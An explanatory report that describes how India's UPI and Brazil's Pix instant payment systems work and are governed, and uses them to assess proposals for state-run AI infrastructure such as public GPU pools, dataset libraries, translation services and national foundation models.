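# What India's UPI and Brazil's Pix teach about governing state-run AI infrastructure

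## How UPI and Pix work

UPI and Pix are the instant payment systems of India and Brazil. Anyone with a phone and a bank account can use them to pay a shop or a friend within seconds, at any hour, whichever bank the recipient uses. India launched UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, in 2016. A not-for-profit company, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), runs it under the supervision of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). Brazil's central bank, Banco Central do Brasil (BCB), launched Pix in November 2020 and runs it directly. *Digital Public Infrastructure and the Future of Digital Payments* (Mukherjee and Arkalji, 2026) puts UPI's share of the world's real-time payments in 2024 at 48 per cent and Pix's at 15 per cent, which makes them the two most used systems of their kind.

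UPI and Pix are payment rails, shared systems of messages, rules and settlement through which money moves between accounts at different institutions. Settlement is the final step, when the institutions pay each other. The rails take no deposits from the public and make no loans. Banks and other regulated firms keep the accounts, and they compete with technology companies to build the apps. This arrangement of one shared system and many competing firms appeals to governments that now want to offer computing power or AI models as public infrastructure.

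### A shop payment through UPI

Suppose a customer pays a grocer ₹200 with PhonePe. PhonePe is a third-party app that starts the payment but does not hold the customer's money, and it can reach UPI only through a sponsor bank. The grocer has a QR code on the counter that contains a UPI address in the form name@handle. *UPI 102*, a guide on the blog of the payments company Setu, describes a similar PhonePe payment in which ICICI Bank is the sponsor. The steps are as follows.

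1. The customer scans the code, enters the amount and types a PIN. The PIN screen is NPCI's own software, which every UPI app has to contain, and it encrypts the PIN on the phone.
2. PhonePe's server checks that the request comes from the phone that the customer registered. It then forwards the request to NPCI through ICICI.
3. NPCI's central computer, the switch, now has the customer's authorisation and account number, but it has only an address for the grocer. It sends that address to the bank that issued it, using a message that Oracle's *India Unified Payments Interface*, a manual for banking software, lists for the purpose. The bank supplies the account behind the address.
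4. NPCI sends a debit request to the customer's bank, which decrypts the PIN, checks it and takes ₹200 from the account.
5. NPCI sends a credit request to the grocer's bank, which adds ₹200 to the grocer's account. Oracle's *India UPI* describes this pair of requests from the banks' side.

Besides NPCI, a UPI payment can involve up to four banks: one behind each of the two apps and one behind each of the two accounts. One bank may fill several of these roles. An early version of NPCI's *Unified Payments Interface Procedural Guidelines* splits the check on the payer between two of them. The bank behind the payer's app verifies the phone and the payer's own bank checks the PIN, so a thief needs both the phone and the PIN. The app maker never handles a readable PIN.

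At this point the grocer's bank has credited the grocer with ₹200 that the customer's bank still owes it. Under NPCI's *Settlement Process*, NPCI adds up what each bank owes and is due, and settles only the net difference by debiting and crediting the accounts that the banks keep at the RBI. If Bank A's customers have paid ₹10 million to Bank B's customers and received ₹7 million from them, only ₹3 million moves. Until settlement, banks are in effect lending to one another, and the early guidelines rely on a guarantee arrangement from NPCI's older payment products to cover the risk of this lending.

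According to its own list of each party's duties, NPCI writes the rules, approves the banks and apps that take part, routes the messages and may audit any participant. The sponsor bank registers the app's users and must make sure the app's systems are secure. It must also let each user link an account at any bank on UPI, so a PhonePe user doesn't need an account at ICICI.

### The same payment through Pix

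A Brazilian customer would most likely open their own bank's app. The sequence here comes from Banco Central do Brasil's step-by-step manual, *Manual de Fluxos do Processo de Efetivação do Pix*.

The grocer's till shows a dynamic QR code, made for this one sale. The customer's bank uses the code to locate the bill and fetch its details from the grocer's bank. It then sends the grocer's Pix key to the key directory, a BCB database that links each key (a phone number, tax number, e-mail address or random code) to an account. The directory returns the account and the identity of its holder. The app shows the customer who will receive the money, and the customer confirms. A static code, which a shop prints once and reuses, works the same way, except that the bank doesn't fetch a bill.

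The customer's bank then blocks the amount in the customer's account and sends an order to the BCB's settlement system. That system blocks the same amount in that bank's own account at the BCB and passes the details to the grocer's bank. The grocer's bank checks that the grocer's account is valid, enters a provisional credit and sends its agreement. The BCB then moves the money from one bank's account to the other's. The two banks make the customer's debit and the grocer's credit final only after this transfer.

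Pix settles each payment individually and immediately, while UPI lets debts between banks build up and then nets them. *Princípios para Infraestruturas do Mercado Financeiro* (2026), the Banco Central do Brasil's self-assessment of the settlement system, explains that if the paying bank's account holds too little, the system rejects the payment, with no queue and no credit. No bank is left waiting for another to pay, but banks must keep money ready in their accounts at all hours. More than 900 institutions take part, either through their own account or through an institution that has one.

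Brazil also has a counterpart to the Indian third-party app, called a payment initiator. It looks up the key, asks for the customer's consent and passes the order to the customer's bank through Open Finance, Brazil's set of standard connections between financial firms. The bank then asks the customer to authenticate and confirm. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) records 64.5 million payments made this way in 2025, more than eight times the 2024 figure but less than 0.1 per cent of all Pix payments.

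| Task | UPI | Pix |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the customer's order | Third-party app or bank app | App of the payer's institution; rarely, a payment initiator |
| Finding the payee's account | The bank that issued the payee's address | The BCB's key directory |
| Checking the payer | Sponsor bank (phone) and payer's bank (PIN) | The payer's institution |
| Passing messages between institutions | NPCI | BCB |
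| Moving money between institutions | NPCI instructs; accounts at the RBI; net | BCB; accounts at the BCB; one payment at a time |

The state does more in Brazil, where the central bank runs the directory, messaging and settlement. In India, the central bank provides the settlement accounts, and NPCI, a company, does most of the rest. The difference in lookup also affects users. The handle in a UPI address identifies the bank that issued it. A Pix key is stored in a central directory, and its owner can move it to another institution, like keeping a phone number when changing networks. Banco Central do Brasil counted 105.8 million such moves by the end of 2025.

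### Interoperability and network effects

Suppose ten people in a village use phone wallets. Six have wallet A, four have wallet B, and money cannot move between the two. Each of the six people on A can pay five others, which gives 30 possible pairs of payer and payee. B adds 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 42. If both wallets connect to a shared rail, each of the ten people can pay the other nine, which gives 90 pairs. Keeping the wallets closed therefore rules out more than half of the possible pairs. In general, if wallet i has nᵢ users and there are N users in total, closed wallets allow the sum of nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) pairs and connected wallets allow N(N − 1).

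In the closed version, B also tends to fall further behind. An eleventh villager can pay six people by joining A but only four by joining B. She will probably choose A even if B is cheaper, which gives the twelfth a stronger reason to do the same. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that each new user makes the service more useful to the others. People can carry both wallets, but they have to split their money between two balances, and every shop has to display two codes.

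On the shared rail, the newcomer can reach all ten villagers from either wallet, and a third wallet with no users can offer the same reach on its first day. This is called interoperability. It has a large effect on competition because a wallet can no longer attract customers just by having more users than its rivals. Larger wallets still have other advantages, such as a bigger budget for cashback. The network effect now favors the rail, since a rival rail would have to start with no users. Whoever controls the rail therefore has the power that the owner of wallet A would have had.

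### Why India and Brazil built them

When India designed UPI, it already had an instant system for moving money between banks, NPCI's Immediate Payment Service. But the payer had to enter an account number and a bank code, or a phone number and a separate identifier. NPCI's early guidelines describe UPI as a single interface over NPCI's existing systems, with simpler addresses. The guidelines also let people use another bank's app if their own bank had a poor one or none.

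UPI needed people with bank accounts, and many Indians had recently opened one. Mukherjee and Arkalji report that Jan Dhan Yojana, a government programme begun in 2014, brought almost half a billion people into the banking system within a decade. The share of adults with an account rose from 34 per cent in 2011 to 89 per cent in 2024.

On 8 November 2016, a few months after UPI's launch, the government cancelled the ₹500 and ₹1,000 notes, which made up about 86 per cent of India's cash by value. This demonetisation gave shops and customers an urgent reason to try paying by phone. It may have helped UPI to start, but it is unlikely to explain the scale UPI later reached. The monthly counts that Mukherjee and Arkalji reproduce show that UPI carried only about 10 million payments in July 2017, eight months after the cancellation. It carried about 270 million in July 2018, 1.5 billion in July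 2020 and 19.5 billion in July 2025. Most of this growth came when banknotes were plentiful again, so the spread of accounts and smartphones is a more likely explanation.

Brazil took a slower route. *Open-access PIX*, a study of the system's political origins, traces Pix to 2005, when the BCB identified poor interoperability between payment services, close ties between banks and card operators, and heavy use of cash. A 2013 law extended the BCB's authority to non-bank payment firms. In 2018 the BCB brought 130 institutions into a working group on instant payments. It said it would prefer a market solution but warned that it might provide the infrastructure itself. By December of that year it had signalled that it would operate the system.

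To explain why the BCB built a system when it could have regulated private ones, the study emphasizes the bank's long struggle to establish its authority, which left it protective of its territory, and the lessons it took from other central banks. In China, two technology companies had come to dominate payments with WeChat and AliPay. João Manuel de Mello, a former BCB director, cited China's difficulties with interoperability and control as a reason for a public system.

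On 15 June 2020, WhatsApp announced that users in Brazil could send money through the app. Eight days later, the BCB and the competition authority both suspended the service. The BCB cited risks to competition, efficiency and privacy. Pix opened on 16 November. According to the study's interpretation, the BCB understood that a private network would be very hard to dislodge once established, and that Pix had to come first.

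That leaves Brazil's large banks, which earned fees from the transfers that Pix would make free for individuals, and which had the means to lobby against it. *Open-access PIX* offers several reasons why they did not block it:

- Five banks held 85 per cent of bank assets. Two of the five belonged to the state and were unlikely to oppose a government project. Two more were Brazilian-owned and could not credibly threaten to leave.
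- The banks had many other dealings with the BCB, including a very profitable business in government bonds, and little wish to spoil the relationship over one product.
- Fees on current accounts made up only about 6 per cent of the largest banks' operating revenue. The five lost about R$2.6 billion of this income when transfer fees disappeared, but at the three private banks it had nearly stabilised by the end of 2021.
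- Pix brought in new customers who had previously used only cash.

The argument is persuasive for the launch, but it is a weaker guide to the banks' interests since then because the revenue figures stop in 2021. In that year, payments from people to businesses were 14 per cent of Pix transactions. By 2025 they were 43 per cent, and Pix had also become a rival to the banks' card business. Balance sheets alone also cannot show whether the banks did not mind Pix or saw no point in fighting a regulator with wide powers over them. Both explanations are probably partly true, so a government with a weaker regulator should not count on its banks to acquiesce.

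### How much the two systems carry

UPI carried about 228 billion payments in 2025, worth about ₹300 trillion, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Payment System Report, December 2025* (2026). It had carried 39 billion in 2021. In the second half of 2025 it accounted for 85.5 per cent of India's non-cash payments by number but 9.5 per cent by value, because large transfers between banks and companies go through other systems. Shops needed little equipment to accept UPI, and at the end of 2025 India had 731 million UPI QR codes, compared with 11.5 million card terminals.

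Banco Central do Brasil reports 79.8 billion Pix payments in 2025, worth R$35.3 trillion. In December, 148 million people, about 86 per cent of the population over 14, sent or received at least one.

The two totals do not measure quite the same thing. Both include transfers between friends and relatives as well as purchases. In Brazil, 44 per cent of Pix payments went from one person to another, about as many as went from people to businesses. Payments between companies made up only 4 per cent of Pix payments but 47 per cent of their value, which raises the average. The mean Pix payment was about R$440 ($79) and the median R$36, while the mean UPI payment was ₹1,313 ($15), at roughly 5.6 reais and 87 rupees to the dollar. Pix therefore moved more money than UPI, around $6.3 trillion against $3.4 trillion, with about a third as many payments.

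The BCB's settlement system does not handle Pix payments between accounts at the same institution, which the institution books internally, or payments between two small institutions that settle through the same larger one. The system processed just over 56 billion payments in 2024, while the official Pix total was 63.4 billion, and these internal payments would account for the gap. The Reserve Bank of India does not state whether its UPI totals include payments between two customers of one bank. If they do not, the comparable Pix figure would be about a tenth lower. On either basis, UPI handles far more payments than Pix, though India has roughly seven times as many people as Brazil.

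## What state-run AI infrastructure is, and the argument for treating it like a payment rail

State-run AI infrastructure means computing power, data, models or AI services that a public body provides to many users, whether it runs them itself or hires others to. Indian officials usually present it as the next part of the country's digital public infrastructure, which already includes UPI. Sankritik and Shetty's *Digital Public Infrastructure*, a background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, defines digital public infrastructure as shared digital systems that perform important functions at scale, follow public-interest rules and support both public and private services.

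That definition would fit many things, and Indian law doesn't narrow it. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) point out in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* that no Indian statute defines digital public infrastructure or specifies what safeguards it must have. In AI, the phrase can refer to a pool of processors, a library of datasets, a translation service or a large model. These differ so much in cost and risk that an argument for one may not apply to another.

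### Four kinds of AI infrastructure

Training a large AI model can take thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, running for weeks or months. Few universities or start-ups can buy that many. A public pool of computing power lets them use GPUs free or at a reduced price.

India's pool belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with about ₹104 billion over five years. Researchers, start-ups and government bodies apply through an online portal, and private data-centre companies supply the chips. Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) reports that the pool has more than 38,000 GPUs, at a subsidised price of ₹65 an hour, which it puts at nearly one third of the global average. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), citing a reply in parliament, reports that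 the government had approved 237 projects and granted them 9.3 million GPU hours by August 2026. That averages about 39,000 hours per project, enough to run 50 GPUs for a month.

Together, the 237 grants would occupy a pool of 38,000 GPUs for only about ten days. The count may leave out time for the companies building foundation models, so actual use could be much higher. But the low figure fits what a senior official said in October 2026, quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026): "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government still plans to add 10,000 GPUs and will probably encourage the suppliers to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates until Indian demand picks up.

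Other governments have similar pools. In September 2026 the Indian state of Gujarat opened one to institutions, selected start-ups and its own departments, according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026). The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers one portal to computing resources owned by many organisations. Its pilot had supported more than 340 projects across 40 states, according to Vota (2026), *Why India's Digital Public Infrastructure Will Democratize AI Usage*. Brazil's national AI plan, announced in 2024 with a budget of about R$23 billion over four years, includes a public supercomputer.

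Public datasets are the second kind. AIKosh, also part of the IndiaAI Mission, is a national library of data and models for developers. In February 2026 it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models from government and private sources. It is less open than a public library because contributors control who may use what they upload. By December 2025 AIKosh had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of India's Principal Scientific Adviser, lists 5,722 datasets and 251 models for that month, which makes a little over four downloads per item. That average doesn't suggest heavy use so far, though it can mislead, since one good collection of recorded speech may matter more than thousands of small tables.

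Jain also describes the state of Telangana's data exchange, which has no central library. Universities, companies and departments share data through it while the raw files stay with their owners. The state aims to make 2,000 datasets ready for AI use between 2025 and 2030.

A shared AI service does a complete task for other people's websites and apps. India's main example is Bhashini, a government translation and speech service launched in July 2022. Suppose a farmer asks a question in Marathi on an English-only website. One model turns the speech into text and another translates the text. After the website answers, a model translates the reply into Marathi and a speech model reads it aloud. The website's owner needs no AI of its own, but each exchange takes four steps of AI processing. The Press Information Bureau reports that Bhashini has more than 350 models, covers over 36 languages and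 has more than 450 active customers. It also connects to UPI and to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, according to Larson, Pande and Chatterjee's *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*.

The most ambitious kind is a publicly operated foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. A public body can publish the model's trained parameters (open weights), so that anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model, or it can run the model itself and answer users' requests. Publishing costs the public body less because users then pay for inference, the computing needed for each answer. In September 2025, Switzerland published the weights of Apertus, a model developed by two federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre.

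India's programme includes both public institutions and companies. IIT Bombay, a public university, leads BharatGen, which has released multilingual models. The Press Information Bureau describes BharatGen's purpose as supporting research, start-ups and public-sector applications. Most of the other developers are companies. The IndiaAI Mission has chosen 20 proposals, for 12 large multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) and eight small language models, and the applicants keep the intellectual property. Sarvam AI, one of those applicants, has launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. A subsidised company model may be worth having, but it isn't public infrastructure in the sense that UPI is. The equivalent in payments would have been for the government to subsidise PhonePe and let the company own the result.

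These kinds of infrastructure depend on one another. Developers need computing power and datasets to train models, and then more computing power to run them as services. A government can provide one part and leave the rest to the market, so it has to decide which part most resembles a payment rail.

### The argument for a "UPI moment"

Senior Indian officials have compared public AI infrastructure to UPI. Deccan Chronicle's *After UPI Success, India Plans Public Digital Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for information technology, said in February 2026 that the government was working on a UPI-like public infrastructure for AI. Many models would run on a common structure, and some of the resulting services would be free to much of the population. Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Set to Simplify the Common Man's Life Just Like UPI*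 reports that Abhishek Singh, as chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, also compared the mission to UPI because of its wide accessibility and relevance to daily life.

Officials tend to state the comparison without the reasoning. Economists, consultants and advocates of digital infrastructure supply more of it, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most people and firms will need AI, as they now need a way to pay.
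2. A few companies, mostly foreign, control the best models and the computing power behind them, and high costs keep others out.
3. India met a similar problem in payments with a public rail on which private apps compete.
4. AI also divides into a layer that everyone can share and a layer of competing applications.
5. The state should therefore provide the shared layer.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that AI will be widely needed. The economist Chidambaran Iyer argues in Policy Circle's *Public AI infrastructure can give India its next UPI moment* that Indian workers will need AI tools to train for new tasks and raise their productivity. If he is right, a country that can't get AI on reasonable terms has a serious problem.

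Good evidence supports the claim about concentration, at least for computing power and investment. Jain cites an estimate that India has less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while the United States and China together have over 70 per cent. Vota, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $109 billion in 2024, about 12 times the Chinese figure. *Public AI* (2024), a proposal for publicly provided AI, attributes the growing concentration of power partly to the high cost of development. *Digital renaissance* (Charagondla and Mehta, 2026) criticises dependence on foreigners, arguing that the West built the digital rails and everyone else paid a toll to use them.

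Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar, is a prominent dissenter on this point. In a talk recounted in *The Wrong Scale*, an essay by a product consultant, he held that AI models are becoming commodities, that buyers have plenty of choice, and that using models matters more than owning them. A government that accepted this might build a translation service on whichever models were cheapest and never train one. *The Wrong Scale* rejects that conclusion. The consultant switches between AI tools all the time and finds this rational for one person, but thinks it is a poor guide to national strategy. The disagreement is about whether buyers will continue to have a choice. A country can safely rent models while several suppliers compete for its business, but it would be exposed if they raised prices together or if a foreign government cut off access. Nilekani's argument is also weaker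 for chips than for models, because even a freely available model needs chips to run on.

The appeal to India's own record is stronger than most historical analogies, because UPI reached enormous scale and private apps competed on it. Iyer also cites C-DOT, a state body that in the 1980s designed a cheap telephone exchange that could work in harsh rural conditions. C-DOT transferred the design to several Indian manufacturers, and competition between them brought prices down. Iyer draws the same lesson from C-DOT and UPI, that the state should invest in a core capability and let private firms build on it. But the two arrangements are quite different, because C-DOT handed over a design and left the rest to manufacturers, which is close to publishing a model's weights, while UPI needs an operator continuously, which is closer to running a model for the public.

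Some critics think the record is more mixed than officials suggest. SFLC.in's *DPI*, from an Indian digital-rights group, objects that the layers of India's digital infrastructure remain largely closed-source, so outsiders can't inspect or reuse the software as freely as the word "public" implies. In a comment under Vota's article, Nathaniel Calhoun warns that a strategy suited to India's huge population, fast growth and unusually developed technology sector could harm countries without those conditions. Pix offers some reassurance because it succeeded in a much smaller country, but Brazil is still a large middle-income country with a capable central bank.

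The argument for treating state-run AI infrastructure like a payment rail depends mostly on the claim that AI divides into layers. Sankritik and Shetty describe successful digital infrastructure as an hourglass. A small set of common standards forms the narrow waist, with many applications above it and many technologies below. In UPI, the waist consists of the addresses and messages that every participant has to use. PhonePe and Google Pay can differ freely above it, and banks can keep their own software below it.

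Advocates disagree about what the waist would be in AI. For Vaishnaw, it is a common structure for many models. David Menezes of the EkStep Foundation, which worked on earlier parts of India's digital infrastructure, wants public data platforms that any institution or start-up can build on, according to StratNewsGlobal's *From Aadhaar to AI*. Iyer wants a publicly funded Indian model. Larson and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group want shared data, shared computing power, and rules on consent and accountability for both. All of them cite UPI, but a government would spend its money on quite different things depending on whose proposal it followed.

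The most literal version is a gateway that gives applications a standard way to reach AI models. An article in *The Hindu* in July 2026, which SuperKalam's *The next DPI* (2026) summarises, proposes one called the Unified Intelligence Interface. The developer of a crop-advice app could write its software once and then switch between different companies' models. Civilsdaily, a study site for civil-service candidates, describes a further condition that anyone who trains a model with subsidised computing power or public datasets would have to release it with open weights. That would reverse the IndiaAI Mission's current terms, under which applicants keep the rights. A similar scheme, the Unified AI Layer, has already reached the prime minister. The Mainstream's *India moves toward a "UPI for AI" with focus on scale* names Sravanth Aluru and the Avataar team among those who shaped it. Avataar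 also has a video model that the IndiaAI Mission supports, so one of the gateway's designers could also supply models through it.

A gateway is closest to a shared AI service, and it would probably be cheap to build because the expensive models are separate from it. But it would leave much of the concentration problem unsolved. If only two companies had models worth using, a common interface would make switching between them easier but wouldn't create a third competitor.

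People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much the state should own. Vota recommends that poorer countries follow India's approach, describes it as "government ownership for core infrastructure", and cites Jain's white paper in support. This misreads Jain, who writes that wider access can't come from state-owned infrastructure alone and wants public standards and access systems to complement private investment. The GPUs in the national pool come from private companies. Vota also praises India for starting with simple directories and adding shared data access and computing later, but Jain presents that sequence as advice about what to do next. Jain warns against treating the approach as a solution to every problem and notes that a badly designed access system could create new bottlenecks for small institutions.

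It is also unclear what India is short of. Iyer calls computing power the binding constraint, but the official who spoke to Business Standard described suppliers with too few customers. Both could be right. A team that wants thousands of the newest chips for months may be unable to get them while smaller or older ones sit idle, and a start-up may lack the data or engineers to use even cheap computing power. If a lack of data or engineers explains much of the low uptake, more GPUs would do little to help.

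### The features of payments on which the argument relies

UPI and Pix had good institutions behind them, but payments also have at least five features that make a single shared system attractive. The table is a first judgement of which kinds of AI infrastructure appear to share those features.

| Feature of payments | Computing pool | Datasets | Shared AI service | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
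| Each new user makes the system more useful to the others | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| The correct output is known in advance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One more use costs almost nothing | No | Yes | No | Only for whoever publishes the weights |
| The design lasts for years | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| The system's records are narrow | Partly | Yes | No | Only if users run it themselves |

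Datasets are the most like a payment rail, and foundation models are among the least like one. This is a problem for the argument, because many people who talk about a "UPI moment" for AI have a national model in mind.

**UPI becomes more valuable as more people use it**, and this network effect extends to banks and merchants as well as customers, as Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes. A busy computing pool works the other way, because a processor that one team is using is unavailable to the next. A farmer who asks Bhashini a question in Marathi gains nothing directly when someone else asks one in Tamil, but may gain indirectly when other users correct bad translations, contribute data or write tools for a popular open model. A gateway might have a stronger network effect than any of the four, because more applications would attract more models, and vice versa.

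**A payment has a fully specified output.** If a customer orders a payment of ₹200 to a grocer, the grocer should receive ₹200, and every bank on the system can check whether that happened. An hour on a particular type of GPU is nearly as easy to define, and a dataset is the same file for everyone who downloads it. A model's output is harder to specify, because a sentence can have several good translations and many bad ones that look good. A standard interface can fix the format of a request to a model but not the quality of the answer. This also limits the comparison between models and banks, because a developer who changes models may get different advice for the same farmer, while a customer who changes banks can still expect the grocer to receive the same amount.

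**An extra payment costs very little.** Once the switch and the banks' systems are running, it takes only a few more short messages. Copying a dataset is similarly cheap. But Bhashini has to run its models again for each new request, and a GPU hour can be used only once. Publishing a model's weights moves the cost of running it to the people who download them, which may be reasonable for a company but doesn't much help a village school without a server. United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) accordingly recommends a public strategy for computing power that covers running models as well as developing and adapting them.

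A payment rail can keep the same basic design for years, but only some AI infrastructure can. UPI has done the same basic job for ten years, although NPCI has added to it. A recorded conversation in a rare language may stay useful for just as long, while a table of crop prices goes out of date quickly. A computing pool can keep its portal through several generations of chips, and Bhashini can replace the models behind its interface without every website having to change. Foundation models go out of date much faster. Larson and colleagues observe that stronger models now appear almost every month, and Iyer, who favours a public model, accepts that it would need repeated training runs. A government that builds a foundation model is therefore also committing to build its replacements.

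A payment record contains little more than the two parties, the amount and the time. Over a year, such records can reveal a great deal about someone's life, but the designers know in advance which fields they will contain. People can type anything into a translation service or a chatbot, including a medical complaint or a letter to a lawyer. A computing pool needs to record only who used how many hours, though users' data may sit on the supplier's machines while they work. A dataset library can also keep simple download records, whatever the datasets contain. With open weights, what is recorded and who holds it depend on who runs the model. A hospital that runs it on its own computers can keep all its requests in the building.

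## Who runs the system and who regulates it

Any shared system has an owner, an operator, a rule-writer and a supervisor, although one institution can be all four. Suppose a ₹200 payment to a grocer hangs for an hour because the central computer is overloaded. The operator has to get the computer working again, and the owner must pay for more servers. The rule-writer may set a deadline for returning the customer's money. The supervisor checks whether the others did their jobs and can punish them if they didn't.

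| Role | UPI | Pix |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | NPCI, whose shareholders are mostly banks | BCB |
| Operator | NPCI | BCB |
| Rule-writer | NPCI, within limits that the RBI sets | BCB |
| Supervisor | RBI, through its Payments Regulatory Board | BCB |

### India: the banks own the operator

The RBI and the Indian Banks' Association set up NPCI in 2008 to run the country's retail payment systems. Ten banks founded it, some state-owned and some private. By 2016 it had 56 bank shareholders, and in 2020 it also sold shares to other kinds of payment firm. It is a not-for-profit company under section 8 of India's Companies Act, so it must spend any surplus on its own work and can't pay dividends. The shareholders may still gain from owning it, because banks compete with PhonePe and Google Pay for customers and NPCI writes the rules for both.

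NPCI can do this only with the RBI's permission, because the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007 bars anyone from running a payment system that the RBI hasn't authorised. The RBI can also set technical standards, inspect the operator, give it binding orders and withdraw its authorisation. The RBI is very unlikely to withdraw NPCI's authorisation, because most of the country's non-cash payments would stop. Its power to give orders therefore matters more in practice.

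NPCI's UPI and Services Steering Committee, whose members come from participating institutions, considers changes to the system, including changes to fees. This lets the firms that must carry out a change point out problems before it happens. The committee also gives its members an advantage, and a start-up that hasn't launched yet is unlikely to have a seat.

NPCI has a further conflict of interest because it owns BHIM, an app that competes with PhonePe, and RuPay, a card brand that competes with Visa and Mastercard. In 2022, India began letting people link credit cards to UPI, starting with RuPay alone. The RBI made that decision although it owns no card brand, so a separate regulator can evidently favour the national product too.

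The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises payments through a new Payments Regulatory Board. According to the RBI's *Constitution of the Payments Regulatory Board*, the board replaced a committee of the RBI's central board on 9 May 2025, under a 2017 amendment. Three of its six members come from the RBI: the governor, who chairs it, a deputy governor and an executive director. The government nominates the other three. They are the top civil servants of the Department of Financial Services and the information technology ministry, and Aruna Sundararajan, a retired civil servant who once ran that ministry. The governor has the casting vote in a tie.

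The Department of Financial Services looks after the government's stakes in the state-owned banks, several of which founded NPCI. Its secretary therefore helps to regulate a company that those banks partly own. Shops, users and third-party apps have no seat on the board. The Reserve Bank of India's *1st Meeting of Payments Regulatory Board* (2026) reports that members discussed a draft plan for payments up to 2028 and gave "strategic guidance". This suggests the board will leave daily supervision to the RBI's staff, though one meeting is limited evidence.

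India nearly chose a more independent regulator. In 2018 a committee of senior officials proposed a payments board outside the RBI, whose chair the government would appoint in consultation with the RBI. In a dissent published that October, the RBI argued that payments are closely linked to money and banking, which it already supervised, and that nobody had shown the existing arrangement to be inefficient. It wanted any new board to stay within the RBI, with the governor as chair.

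The committee had a reasonable case, because the RBI runs India's system for large transfers and another for ordinary bank transfers. A regulator outside the RBI would have had no system of its own to protect. But a chair chosen by ministers would have been closer to the government, which owns the state banks, so the proposal would have reduced one conflict of interest and increased another. The RBI eventually got most of what it wanted, although the government received half the seats.

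Competition can also discipline an operator, and the RBI tried to introduce it. In August 2020 it invited companies to apply for licences to run new national payment systems alongside NPCI's. Each applicant needed at least ₹5 billion in capital and, unlike NPCI, could seek a profit. The RBI hoped to reduce the country's dependence on a single operator and to encourage new ideas. Groups that included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Reliance and Tata companies prepared bids. The RBI licensed none of them, and in 2023 a deputy governor said that none of the proposals had been innovative enough.

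That explanation is plausible, since a second rail, even one connected to UPI, would have had to offer something better than a free service that already reached everybody. Worries about giving foreign technology companies a share in the rail may have mattered as much. Whatever the reason, India now relies almost entirely on supervision to keep NPCI in check.

### Brazil: one central bank in every role

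The Central Bank of Brazil's *Resolution BCB 1, of August 12, 2020* (2020) established Pix, approved its rules and required larger institutions to join. The rulebook includes twelve manuals, on matters from the use of the Pix brand to disputes and sanctions. The central bank therefore sets the rules for banks, runs Pix, and punishes banks that break the rules.

Article 4 of the resolution requires the BCB, in managing Pix, to ensure that different institutions and parts of the industry are represented, that access is non-discriminatory, and that conflicts of interest are mitigated. The last duty is unusual in an operator's own rules, and suggests that the BCB anticipated the objection. But the BCB wrote the article and can amend it, and the resolution does not create an outside body to enforce it.

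The Pix Forum doesn't fill that gap. Its members include banks and other participants, technology suppliers, clearing houses, and national associations of the people and businesses that use Pix. The BCB coordinates the forum, chooses its topics and decides how often it meets. The BCB has to analyse and answer members' contributions, but the forum only advises. The competition and consumer authorities attend if the BCB invites them.

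The BCB is protected mainly against politicians. A law of February 2021 ended its formal subordination to a ministry and gave its governor and directors fixed four-year terms that don't all end with the president's. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, and the president can dismiss them only on limited grounds, in some cases with the Senate's consent. The law came three months after Pix opened, so formal autonomy can't explain how Brazil built the system. The BCB already had long experience, skilled staff and legal authority over payments. The law may matter more from now on, because a minister who wants to use Pix for political purposes can't simply replace the people who run it.

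The BCB's independence from ministers does not help a card company that thinks the BCB treats it unfairly. The company can go to the courts or the competition authority, but its ordinary regulator is the BCB itself.

### Does the BCB compete with the firms it regulates?

The argument that the BCB has a conflict of interest has five premises:

1. The BCB owns and operates Pix.
2. Pix competes with cards, wallets and other private ways to pay.
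3. The BCB regulates the companies that provide them.
4. The BCB benefits when Pix succeeds.
5. No independent safeguard prevents the BCB from writing rules that help Pix at those companies' expense.

Brazil's central bank (BCB) has the means and a motive to favour Pix, so outsiders can't assume its rules are fair.

Nobody disputes that the BCB owns and operates Pix while regulating other payment companies. A March 2026 US government report on trade barriers, covered in The Rio Times' *Brazil's Central Bank Fires Back at U.S. Over Pix* (2026), says the BCB "created, owns, operates, and regulates" Pix. The disagreement is over whether the BCB also competes with those companies. The BCB says it provides neutral infrastructure on which private firms compete and is not a competitor itself. Brazil's foreign ministry made a similar case in August 2025, arguing that having the central bank in charge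 is what ensures neutrality, according to *US Tariffs Target Brazil's Pix, Raising Stakes for Card Networks*.

The BCB has no retail customers and little reason to care whether someone pays from an account at Itaú or Nubank, so banks have little reason to fear that it will favour a rival. Visa has more reason to worry, because the BCB can treat every bank alike and still take business from card networks. Pix payments are an alternative to card payments, whether or not the BCB sees itself as a competitor. The Next Web (2026) reports that Pix accounted for about 42 per cent of Brazil's online purchases in 2025, narrowly ahead of credit cards.

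It is harder to say whether the BCB benefits from Pix's success. It has no shareholders, but Pix is the most popular thing it has ever made and could improve its officials' reputations. The public also wants a central bank to provide a cheap and widely used payment system, so favouring Pix would be improper only if the BCB's attachment to its own system led it to block something better for users. The WhatsApp case is the most likely example of this.

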